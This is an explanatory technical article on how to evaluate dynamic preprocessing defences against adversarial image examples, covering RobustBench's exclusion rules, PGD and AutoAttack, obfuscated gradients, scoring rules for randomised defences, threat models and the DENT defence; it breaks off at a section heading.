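# Evaluating dynamic preprocessing defences against adversarial examples: whether it can be done reliably, and what an agreed standard would require

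## What dynamic preprocessing defences are and why RobustBench excludes them

A dynamic preprocessing defence alters every input to a classifier at test time, just before the classifier labels it. The alteration may be random, such as a shift by a few pixels, or computed from the input. The defence is meant to protect the classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has changed very slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Researchers have reported high accuracy under attack for many such defences, but other researchers have repeatedly found better attacks that lowered this accuracy.

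RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, excludes these defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who built the leaderboard, explained in *RobustBench* that no standard test worked across the different techniques, so any score they published might be drastically too high.

### The attacker's budget and robust accuracy

Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinarily trained network in the RobustBench table correctly labels 94.78% of the test images when they are unaltered and 0.00% under attack.

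The attack behind that second number must keep its changes to each image within a fixed limit, written as ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest change to any one value. The attacker may therefore change every colour value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the range. Researchers chose this limit so that the true label should stay the same, and a picture of a frog should still plainly show a frog. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that a good score on the benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

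Write *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and *f* for the classifier, which gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The attacker wins on *x* if some δ within the budget makes the prediction differ from *y*. Robust accuracy is the share of *n* test images on which the attacker cannot win:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c=y_i\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\Big]$$

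The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. This definition assumes that *f* always gives the same output for the same input. The setting is usually white-box, meaning the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights.

The words "for every δ" cause all the trouble. Checking every perturbation is out of the question, and the exact computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search for one successful δ per image, and count the images that survive. An image that withstands every allowed perturbation also withstands the one the search came up with, so the measured accuracy can never fall below the true robust accuracy. It can lie far above it, if the search missed something. The result of an attack is an upper bound, and a poor attack produces a high score for almost any defence.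 (Certificates, which are mathematical proofs of robustness, bound the figure from below. Croce and colleagues left them out of the benchmark because they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.)

On the page of the *RobustBench* software package, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one fairly robust model on 50 images, of which it gets 46 right when nobody attacks. Under a plain gradient attack from a common software library, it gets 29 right, a robust accuracy of 58.0%. A better version of the same attack lowers this to 27, and a further run with a different objective lowers it to 26, or 52.0%. The sample is tiny, and each image counts for two percentage points, but the model and images stayed the same, so the drop from 58.0% to 52.0% came only from improving the attack.

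### How the standard attacks search

The plain attack in that demonstration was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients when engineers train a network, but applies it to the pixels and leaves the weights alone. The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget. Backpropagation then gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that would increase the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong. The attacker moves every value by a small step α in that direction, trims any value that has strayed outside the budget or outside the valid range of colours, and repeats:

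$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)$$

Here *L* is the loss and Π is the trimming, or projection. After the last step, the attacker checks whether the predicted label has changed. Many evaluators repeat the whole search from several starting points and count the defence as having failed on that image if any run succeeds.

Poorly chosen PGD settings make a model look more robust than it is. The simplest setting is the number of steps. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a randomised model, reports that in its own PGD tests the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.80% after 10 steps to 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would have overstated the accuracy by nearly four points, and even 100 steps may not have been enough. Step size also matters, because the search repeatedly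 overshoots its target if the steps are too large and runs out of steps before reaching it if they are too small.

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 so that evaluators would not have to choose such settings. It runs four attacks in a row, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself during the search, and cross-entropy is the usual training loss.
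- APGD with the "difference of logits ratio" loss. This loss takes the margin between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, and divides it by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. That matters because a network with very large scores is so confident that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss can shrink to numerical zero, although its labels are no harder to change.
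- FAB, in a version that aims at particular wrong classes. It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas PGD looks for the largest loss within a fixed budget.
- Square Attack, which is black-box: it uses only the scores that come out of the model and searches by random trial, with no gradients at all.

The ensemble gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for almost all the models Croce and colleagues tested, and close to zero for some published defences. The RobustBench table of late 2020 includes a defence from ICCV 2019 with 0.28% robust accuracy and one from ICLR 2020 with 0.26%, both of them ordinary fixed networks, which are the easiest kind to evaluate.

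### Adversarial training and its dynamic rivals

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. The developer runs an attack such as PGD during training and teaches the network the right label for the attacked images. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

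so that the loss is small even under the worst perturbation the attack can find. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and at test time the network treats every image in the same way. Such a network is a static model. An early version of the method, from 2018, had 44.04% robust accuracy in the late-2020 table, with 87.14% on clean images. By April 2026 the best entry on RobustBench, also an adversarially trained network, had reached 73.71% and 93.68%, with the help of 300 million additional synthetic training images.

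Dynamic defences need less computation at training time because they use an existing classifier, which may have no robustness, and deal with the perturbation when the image arrives. They fall roughly into three families.

Random transformation is the simplest. The attacker has fitted the perturbation to exact pixel positions, so a random shift or rotation may spoil the fit while a real object stays recognisable. One such transformation, which *NIC-RobustBench* (2025) lists under the name "random roll", picks the horizontal or vertical axis and slides the image along it by a random number of pixels, so that whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. (*NIC-RobustBench* is a toolkit for testing image compression and, despite the name, not part of the leaderboard.)

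Purification uses a generative model, a network that has learnt what natural images look like. The best-known example is DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. DiffPure adds enough random noise to the input to mask the attacker's small perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to the classifier. *NADD* (2026), a later proposal of the same type, explains that both adding and removing the noise introduce randomness, and that the removal can take several hundred steps. These steps make DiffPure slow. *NIC-RobustBench* reports about 307 milliseconds per image for DiffPure, compared with half a millisecond for a random roll.

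Inner-optimisation defences solve a new optimisation problem for each input at prediction time. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) studied nine defences that iterate at test time in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. One of them, by Mao and colleagues, takes up to 40 gradient steps to adjust the image before the classifier labels it. Another, by Chen and colleagues, corrects the signals inside the network instead of the image. It assumes that the error caused by an adversarial input grows with each layer. At every layer, it compares the activations (the numbers that the layer passes on) with a simplified reconstruction of them, then uses gradient descent to find small offsets that bring the two closer together. This is not strictly preprocessing, but it poses the same difficulty for evaluators.

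The families overlap. A diffusion purifier, for example, is both random and iterative. Three of the nine defences in the 2022 study had a random element, and all nine were slower than the classifier alone, by factors of 2 to 518.

### Obfuscated gradients

PGD and three of the four parts of AutoAttack depend on gradients. If a defence spoils the gradient, these attacks fail even if adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this obfuscated gradients. It has several causes, each corresponding to something dynamic defences do.

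A defence may leave PGD without a usable gradient. If it rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, a tiny change in a value usually has no effect on the rounded result. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to move in and returns the original image. But a change of eight steps can still move many values across a rounding threshold, and the classifier may be as easy to fool as before.

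The gradient may instead be random. If a defence draws a new shift for every run, the attacker computes the gradient under one shift, but the next prediction uses another.

Long computations produce gradients that exist and are useless. If a defence updates the image *K* times, from $z_0$ to $z_K$, backpropagation through it multiplies *K* matrices of derivatives together:

$$\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial z_K}{\partial z_{K-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\,\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0}$$

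The product vanishes if the factors tend to shrink whatever they multiply, and explodes if they tend to enlarge it. Computing it also means storing or recomputing every intermediate step, which may exceed the available memory for a purifier with hundreds of steps. Researchers sometimes give up and treat the difficulty as evidence that the defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, rejects that reasoning because an attacker with enough resources and a well-designed attack should still get through. It cites the example of DiffPure, which Lee and Kim later defeated.

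Researchers learnt this from a run of broken defences. In 2018 *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, broke a number of recent defences by working around their damaged gradients. The paper introduced BPDA, which replaces the part of a defence that has no usable gradient with a smooth stand-in. Against random defences it used EOT, an existing technique that averages the gradient over many random draws. Evaluators still use both. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published recommendations for evaluating defences, and authors began to test their own proposals with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to the defence under test. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the new defences evaluated this way still broke under better adaptive attacks. When Croce and colleagues planned RobustBench, they looked at these failures, saw that the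 defences that had resisted standard attacks repeatedly shared a few features, and decided to bar those features.

### The three restrictions

RobustBench accepts only classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, and whose forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) is fully deterministic and contains no optimisation loop. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues argue for each of these three restrictions separately.

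RobustBench describes two ways to evaluate defences with zero gradients and finds problems with both. Gradient-free attacks are weaker than gradient-based ones. BPDA can work, but someone has to choose a differentiable stand-in for each defence, so it can hardly be standardised. The paper also says that no defence is known to achieve competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, which suggests that the leaderboard loses little by excluding these defences.

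They concede more in the case of randomness, writing that random components can improve robustness and can even support certificates. But EOT, the common remedy, is not always enough, as Tramèr and colleagues had shown. Randomness also adds noise to the search in both gradient and black-box attacks. And if the label can change from one run to the next, the definition of robust accuracy no longer fits, because the formula above assumes one answer per input. Better attacks would not remove this last objection, since it concerns what the number means. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in practice, scoring a random purifier on a single run per image gives highly variable figures, even when the attack itself averaged over 20 draws.

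The optimisation loop is a problem mainly because it makes evaluation slow and laborious. Backpropagating through the loop is very difficult or takes an extreme amount of computation, and evaluators usually have to attack such defences with a combination of hand-crafted losses, worked out case by case. The computing time alone could make a public benchmark impractical. The MEFA paper reports that a standard evaluation of one purifier, built on an energy-based model (another kind of generative model), takes 13 minutes an image. At that rate, evaluating a single entry on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, one at a time, would take about 90 days. RobustBench's maintainers repeat every evaluation themselves, so they would have to run this computation too.

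Croce and colleagues imposed all three restrictions because they preferred a leaderboard with reliable numbers to one that was open to every defence but might drastically overestimate some of them. They had seen the open approach tried on an earlier site, RobustML, which collected claims of robustness from defenders and relied on the community to attack them, but too few people did. They acknowledged that the restrictions might bias the leaderboard towards certain kinds of model, so they promised to lift them if reliable standardised evaluations for the excluded defences appeared. They named test-time adaptation as a possible next step.

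Two years later Croce, Gowal and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, wrote that the restrictions might unnecessarily limit the development of robust models. The results of their own study nevertheless supported the caution behind the restrictions. All nine defences they tested had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, in one case 33.7% rather than 69.71%, and none was a significant improvement on static defences. Almost every defence required a different combination of attacks, and a standardised test is supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary. The study left out purely random defences, so its results do not show how robust those are.

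### Whether the restrictions still stand

The three restrictions still apply, as far as the project's public pages show. RobustBench's package page still listed them in May 2026, and its description of the leaderboard website on GitHub listed them in November 2025. On the package page, the maintainers write that defences which violate the restrictions often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust, though they exempt defences with provable guarantees from this criticism. Neither page repeats the promise to lift the restrictions.

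However, the wording is not recent. It accompanies an April 2025 release, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, which in August 2025 showed no code changes since the end of March. The restrictions may remain because the maintainers reconsidered them and found no evaluation good enough, or because nobody has revisited the text.

RobustBench's restrictions also don't exclude every model that needs an adaptive attack to be ranked correctly. In April 2026, the second-placed entry was MeanSparse, which adds an extra operation to the network in first place. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first on that test alone, but an attack with BPDA lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the network without the extra operation.

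The boundary of the third restriction is also unclear. The package page lists a network by Kang and colleagues with 64.20% robust accuracy. One of its layers computes its output by solving a differential equation with an iterative numerical method. Whoever admitted the entry presumably did not regard this as an optimisation loop, but Croce, Gowal and colleagues count the same design among the nine test-time defences in their 2022 study because such layers define inference as an optimisation process. They tested a smaller version and measured 52.2% robust accuracy, compared with 53.9% for the underlying static model and 57.76% reported in the original paper.

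## Defining robust accuracy when the same input can get different answers

Croce and colleagues pointed out that the usual formula for robust accuracy does not fit a stochastic defence, whose output for the same input can differ between runs. Researchers have evaluated these defences with at least three other rules. They tend to call the result robust accuracy whichever rule they use, although the rules can give figures that differ by 20 percentage points on the same images under the same attack.

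### One run, a vote, or every attempt

Write *r* for the random numbers that the defence draws in one run, and $f(x;r)$ for the class scores that come out. If the attacker adds the perturbation δ to image *i*, the chance that a run gives the correct label is

$$p_i(\delta)=\Pr_r\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta;r)_c=y_i\Big]$$

For a deterministic model, this value is always 0 or 1. For a stochastic defence, it can be anything in between, and an attacker who cannot predict the next random draw can only try to lower it. In all three definitions below, δ must stay within the budget, $\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$.

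The first is correctness on one random run:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{run}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\delta}\,p_i(\delta)$$

The second is correctness of the averaged prediction. The defence runs many times on the same image, and the class with the highest average score wins:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{vote}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_c \mathbb E_r\big[f(x_i+\delta;r)_c\big]=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\Big]$$

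Majority voting is similar, but it counts how many runs choose each class instead of averaging the scores. The two methods usually give the same answer unless the runs are nearly evenly split.

The third is correctness on every one of *k* attempts, each with a fresh draw:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{k}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{\delta}\,p_i(\delta)^k$$

With a deterministic model, all three scores equal the ordinary robust accuracy. With a stochastic model, the score for *k* attempts cannot exceed the score for one run, while the score for the vote can be higher or lower than one would guess from the single-run score.

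If a classifier gets an adversarial image wrong on 20% of runs, a single run is right 80% of the time. A majority vote over 50 runs fails only if at least 25 of them are wrong, which happens about twice in a million votes. But an attacker who submits the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The defence's measured robustness on this image therefore depends on whether the evaluation scores a single run, a majority vote or repeated attempts.

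| Share of runs that are right | Chance that a vote over 50 runs is right | Chance that all ten attempts are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |
| 80% | over 99.99% | 11% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 6% | 0.01% |

The vote column counts ties as failures and assumes the worst case for the vote, in which all the wrong runs agree on one class. Voting favours the answer that an image gets in most of its runs. An image that is classified correctly 80% of the time therefore becomes more likely to be classified correctly, but one that is classified correctly 40% of the time becomes almost certain to fail.

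### Attackers who can try again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue for counting repeated attempts. They describe an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can submit the same image repeatedly at little cost or risk. The attack requires only the returned label, not gradients or class scores. They call this threat the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

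One comparison is between a random defence and a frozen copy of it, which draws its random numbers once and reuses them for every prediction. On the first attempt at an image, each is right with probability *p*, because the frozen draw was itself random. After that, the frozen copy repeats its answer, while the random defence draws again and is right *N* times in a row with probability $p^N$, which is smaller than *p* unless *p* is 0 or 1. The frozen copy's advantage is only an average, since a bad draw for a particular image lets the attacker succeed on the first attempt. The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps submitting the same image, so it doesn't cover a persistent attacker who alters the image slightly and tries again against a frozen defence.

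Lucas and colleagues tested repetition on randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the resulting labels. They ran the underlying classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the labels into votes, and calculated how often a series of votes would contain at least one error. For comparison, a frozen version used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the random version's accuracy fell below the frozen version's in every setting, even with 100 copies per vote, the number used in the original method. They mention no crafted perturbation, so this experiment seems to measure only the effect of repetition.

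Lucas and colleagues tested whether freezing a defence's randomness makes it less robust by running PGD against random and frozen versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. For a purifier built on an energy-based model, the results were nearly identical. DiffPure's robust accuracy, however, was 88% in its random form and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from its denoising. They advise developers to avoid randomness where possible and otherwise to evaluate a deterministic version alongside the random one.

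The DiffPure result is weaker support than they suggest. A loss of 21 points is not small, and both figures are upper bounds from an earlier attack. Stronger attacks have since reduced the random DiffPure's robust accuracy to between 42% and 46% on the same dataset. If its robustness really is that low, the 88% was high mostly because the changing noise disrupted the attack. That is good reason to think randomness hinders evaluators, but it doesn't show how much real robustness the randomness adds.

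In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues ran each of 512 CIFAR-10 images through a defence ten times. They recorded both the average share of correct runs and the share of images classified correctly on all ten. For DiffPure on unattacked images, these were 90.98% and 76.56%, so nearly a quarter of the images were misclassified at least once in ten runs. Under their own attack, at the usual limit of 8/255, the two scores fell to 42.54% and 22.66%.

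The choice of rule also changes how attacks compare. When Wang and colleagues attacked DiffPure with BPDA, which uses stand-in gradients, the defence was still right on 70.74% of runs. PGD lowered this to 52.73%. When an image had to survive all ten attempts to count, the scores were 36.72% under BPDA and 31.05% under PGD, so the gap between the attacks shrank from 18 points to less than 6. An attack that makes an image fail on one run in three is mediocre by the single-run score, but it succeeds at least once in ten tries about 98% of the time.

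An evaluator who runs the defence once per image cannot recover the ten-attempt score. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate for *M* attempts requires at least *M* draws per image. This is because the average value of anything computed from *N* independent draws is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *N*, but the target, $p^M$, has degree *M*. With too few draws, the natural estimate overstates the defence's robustness on average. In the example above, a single draw is right 80% of the time, so an evaluator relying on one draw would on average estimate the image's chance of surviving ten attempts as 80%, when it is 11%.

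With enough draws the correction is simple. If *s* of *N* draws are right, the unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of *M* draws that contain no error:

$$\widehat{p^M}=\binom{s}{M}\Big/\binom{N}{M}$$

For 40 correct draws out of 50 and ten attempts, this gives 8.3%. The shortcut of raising 40/50 to the tenth power gives 10.7%, and it overestimates on average.

### Scoring the finished attack on fresh draws

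The fullest case for averaging comes from *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, by Du, Hill and Cai. They treat a random purifier as an approximation to a fixed classifier, whose score for each class is the average over infinitely many runs. That average is fixed, so the ordinary definition of robust accuracy applies to it. To estimate it, they save each finished adversarial image, pass it through the defence another 30 or 50 times, and average the scores. These extra runs, called validation draws, are fast because they need no gradients. For the energy-based purifier, validation takes 27 seconds, while the full evaluation takes 13 minutes an image.

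Du, Hill and Cai tested how far the number of draws affects the score. They carried out three trials against DiffPure on the same 60 images:

| Validation draws per image | Robust accuracy in the three trials | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 points |

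With one draw, the defence got 29 images right in one trial and 35 in another. With 50 draws, the range was 33 to 35. Three trials give only a rough idea of the spread, but it shrinks as expected. Even with 50 draws, some images can still get different answers. An image that is classified correctly on 60% of runs is still misclassified in about one vote in ten, and Du, Hill and Cai find 50 draws sufficient only where the correct class is well ahead of the best wrong one. They chose 50 as a compromise between stability and computation on CIFAR-10, and they leave other settings to future work.

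Du, Hill and Cai also rescored the attack from *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023), which adds a loss term at intermediate steps of the purification. Kang, Song and Li had reported that it reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 46.88%. When Du, Hill and Cai ran the DiffAttack code and scored the resulting images on fresh draws, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50. For a second diffusion purifier, the reported figure was 54.69%, and they measured 64.70% with one draw and 67.65% with 50.

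Under their own attack, which computes the gradient through the whole purification, DiffPure's robust accuracy instead fell from 45.69% on one draw to 42.75% on 50. Averaging helps the defence on images it misclassifies in a minority of runs and hurts it on images it misclassifies in most runs. DiffAttack seems to have left many images in the first group, while the stronger attack pushed more of them into the second. Going from one draw to 50 therefore widened the gap between the two attacks from about 10 points to 19.

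### Why the first lucky draw exaggerates an attack

Du, Hill and Cai warn against counting an attack as successful as soon as the defence gives a wrong label at any point during the attack. An attack of 100 steps passes the image through the random defence at least 100 times, and under this rule the defence has to be right every time.

Suppose the attack has no effect and the defence labels the image correctly on 99% of runs. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 runs is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The evaluator will probably record the defence as broken, even though it will classify the same image correctly on about 99 of the next 100 runs. The resulting score is closer to a score for *k* = 100 attempts than to one for a single run or a vote, but *k* was set by the length of the attack and never stated.

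In an example that Du, Hill and Cai plot, the loss is much lower when the classifier first gives a wrong label than it is after about 20 steps, when it has levelled off. A low loss means that the classifier is still more likely to give the correct label, so the first failure was due more to the random draw than to the perturbation. Continuing the attack can make the failure reliable, and fresh validation draws show whether it has.

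It is less clear how much of DiffAttack's original figure came from this. Kang and colleagues treat each classification as a random draw and point out that one failure does not show a low rate of correct answers. They therefore continue to optimise images that the classifier already gets wrong, and the algorithm in their paper keeps the image with the highest loss, not the first one to fail. Du, Hill and Cai also mention fixing problems in earlier implementations, so their rerun may have differed in more than the scoring.

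A related bias can remain when every score uses fresh draws. The algorithm in *DiffHammer* makes ten new draws at each iteration of the attack, and Wang and colleagues argue correctly that these leak no information from the previous step. But the algorithm returns the lowest score from all the iterations, which tends to be lower than the score the same image would get on another set of draws. Scoring the chosen image again on new draws after the search ends removes this bias.

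### Error from small sets of images

More validation draws reduce the noise that comes from the defence. They don't reduce the error that comes from testing only a few images. If a defence gets a share *a* of *n* randomly chosen images right, the 95% interval around that share extends roughly

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At a robust accuracy of 42%, the 95% margin of error is ±12.5 percentage points for 60 images, ±4.3 for 512 and ±1 for the full 10,000. The standard deviation of 1.67 points in the trials with 50 draws therefore measures how much the score varies when the test is repeated on the same 60 images, but gives almost no information about how close the score is to the figure for the whole test set.

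Attacks on purifiers are so slow that evaluations commonly use about 512 images. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, reports an attack run three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images that reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 45.83%, compared with 71.29% in the original DiffPure paper. Sampling error with 512 images is too small to explain that 25-point fall. But *DiffHammer* reports 42.54%, only about 3 points below the *ADBM* figure, and results from two separate samples of 512 images can easily differ by up to 6 points, so these two figures don't show that either attack is stronger. Running both attacks on the same images would make the comparison more reliable because both would face the same easy and hard cases. Repeating one attack on the same images, as in *ADBM*, doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of images.

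Sample size also affects how reliable the rescoring of DiffAttack is. Kang and colleagues say that they used 512 images and averaged over three seeds. If so, even the smaller rise, from 46.88% to 55.49%, is larger than sampling error should produce. However, all six robust accuracies that they report for their attack on this type of purifier on CIFAR-10 correspond to whole numbers of images out of 64 (46.88%, for example, is 30 out of 64). With 512 images, only about one result in eight would fit this pattern by chance, so it is very unlikely that all six would. If the attack in fact ran on 64 images, the interval around 46.88% is about ±12 points, and a different sample could have produced 55.49% with no change in scoring. The higher figure of 61.57% would still fall just outside that interval.

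### Matching the rule to the use

The single-run score suits a system that runs the defence once and gives the attacker little chance to retry, such as an upload filter that suspends an account after the first rejected file. It also describes most purifiers as published. One draw per image is enough to estimate the score without bias. The estimate is noisy on a small test set, but the noise largely cancels over 10,000 images.

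A vote score suits a system that takes a vote when deployed. If the deployed system runs the purifier only once, the score describes a different and much slower defence. At the 307 milliseconds per image that *NIC-RobustBench* measured for DiffPure, 50 runs one after another would take about 15 seconds. *DiffBreak*, which includes a toolkit for computing gradients through diffusion purifiers, proposes making the vote part of the defence. It rejects classification from a single purified copy as invalid and reports that a majority vote over several copies brings a partial gain in robustness, although it also presents an attack that defeats diffusion purification despite the vote. Voting also suits a public benchmark because maintainers who repeat an evaluation should get nearly the same number.

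When an attacker needs only one success and can retry easily, the score for *k* attempts is the relevant one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a login, and they advise anyone deploying a stochastic defence to estimate how many times an attacker could resubmit and to evaluate with at least that many draws. However, the score depends heavily on *k*. As *k* grows, it falls towards zero for every image the defence might misclassify, including images that nobody has attacked. A score for ten attempts should therefore be reported with the clean score for ten attempts, so DiffPure's 22.66% should be compared with 76.56% rather than 90.98%. An operator can also reduce the risk by locking an account after a few tries.

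An evaluator can report results under several rules, because fifty stored predictions per image are enough to calculate the single-run average, the result of a 50-run vote and an unbiased score for any number of attempts up to 50. But the attacker still has to choose which rule to optimise against. Against a single run or repeated attempts, the attacker gains from every reduction in *p*, the probability that a run classifies the image correctly. Against a majority vote with one rival class, the attacker only needs to push *p* clearly below one half, and any further effort is better used on another image.

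## Fixing what the attacker knows and who moves last

Measured robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knew while preparing the perturbation. This is easy to specify for a static model, because anyone who has the weights can reproduce every prediction. A dynamic defence may also rely on random numbers, a set of extra images, or other inputs that arrive at the same time. The evaluator must decide whether the attacker can see or change each of these.

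Security researchers call the full set of assumptions a threat model. Croce and colleagues wrote one for the nine test-time defences they evaluated. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added choices that matter when a defence learns from the inputs it receives.

| What the evaluator must settle | Common choice |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, code and weights | The attacker has them |
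| Random numbers | The attacker knows how the defence draws them, but not the values still to come |
| Extra images the defence consults | The attacker has them if they come with the defence, and otherwise guesses what kind they are |
| Other inputs in the same batch | No common rule: the attacker may control one image or all of them |
| Order of the inputs | The attacker keeps the original order |
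| Anything the defence stores from earlier inputs | No common rule: Chen and colleagues hide it in their experiments |

### Public algorithms and private draws

The practice of giving the attacker the complete defence comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, applies this principle to machine learning. It rejects the assumption that a developer can keep the algorithm secret, even in a black-box setting. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that white-box access gives the most accurate measurement of robustness because it allows the strongest attacks.

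An attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so a defence's true robust accuracy cannot be higher against a fully informed attacker than against a less informed one. Measured accuracy can be higher, because the attack used in the test may be poorly designed to exploit the extra knowledge.

An evaluation need not give the attacker future random draws, since they don't exist yet when the attacker submits the image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* allows a defence to keep a secret that is easy to replace and can't be extracted by querying the system. Fresh draws for each input qualify, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A seed written into the published code does not qualify, because anyone can use it to reproduce the draws. The attacker then faces a deterministic model, like the frozen copies that Lucas and colleagues tested.

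Croce and colleagues withhold the state of the random number generator from the attacker but sometimes fix the seed to see how much the randomness contributes. Fixing the seed lowered the robust accuracy of the defence by Mao and colleagues only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

Some developers have relied on a lasting secret instead. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) publishes its algorithm but transforms each image with a secret key before classification. It assumes that the attacker has neither the key nor the model's output for images transformed with the correct key, which is a strong assumption for a deployed system. Replacing the key requires retraining the model. According to *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024), single-key models lose much of their accuracy under attack once the key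 leaks. The paper's own design uses four sub-models, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed high under APGD when the attacker had one of the keys.

### DENT and the last move

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, built a defence on the idea that a model should respond after the attacker has finished. They call it DENT, for defensive entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If the classifier gives class *c* the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

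$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when all classes are equally likely. An attacker pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, and predictions near a boundary have high entropy. DENT changes the classifier to lower the entropy, which is meant to move its predictions away from the boundary.

It works on batches of 128 test images and leaves most of the network alone. It adjusts only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. DENT re-estimates the averages and variances in these layers from the batch, then uses gradient descent to find a change Δ to their scale and shift parameters:

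$$\Delta^*=\arg\min_{\Delta}\sum_{i}H\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta+\Delta)\big)$$

The adjusted network labels the batch, and DENT restores the original parameters before the next batch. The basic version takes 30 steps and makes one adjustment for the whole batch. The DENT+ variant takes six steps, makes a separate adjustment for each image, and adds a term that favours a variety of predicted classes across the batch. DENT can also blur the images by an amount it sets automatically, but Wang and colleagues found this unnecessary for adversarially trained networks.

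Wang and colleagues argue that DENT has the advantage of the last move. A static network stays the same while PGD attacks it over many steps. DENT updates each time the attacker submits a new version of the image, so the attacker's latest gradient comes from a network that DENT has already replaced. They call this a stale gradient but deny that it amounts to gradient obfuscation, because the update is deterministic, causes no numerical instability, and improves robustness even with a single step.

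An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues had 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. DENT reportedly raised this to 74.7% and DENT+ to 82.3%, not far below the network's 89.6% accuracy on unaltered images. The threat model gave the attacker white-box access to the adaptation parameters as well as the weights.

Wang and colleagues also designed two attacks on the updates. In one, they ran AutoAttack offline against the static network and gave DENT only the finished images. DENT still raised an adversarially trained network's score from 42.0% to 50.0%. In the other, they placed a single adversarial image among 15 ordinary ones so that the batch would look normal. DENT again did better than the static network when allowed up to ten steps. They concluded that moving last was still an advantage.

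### Simulating the reply

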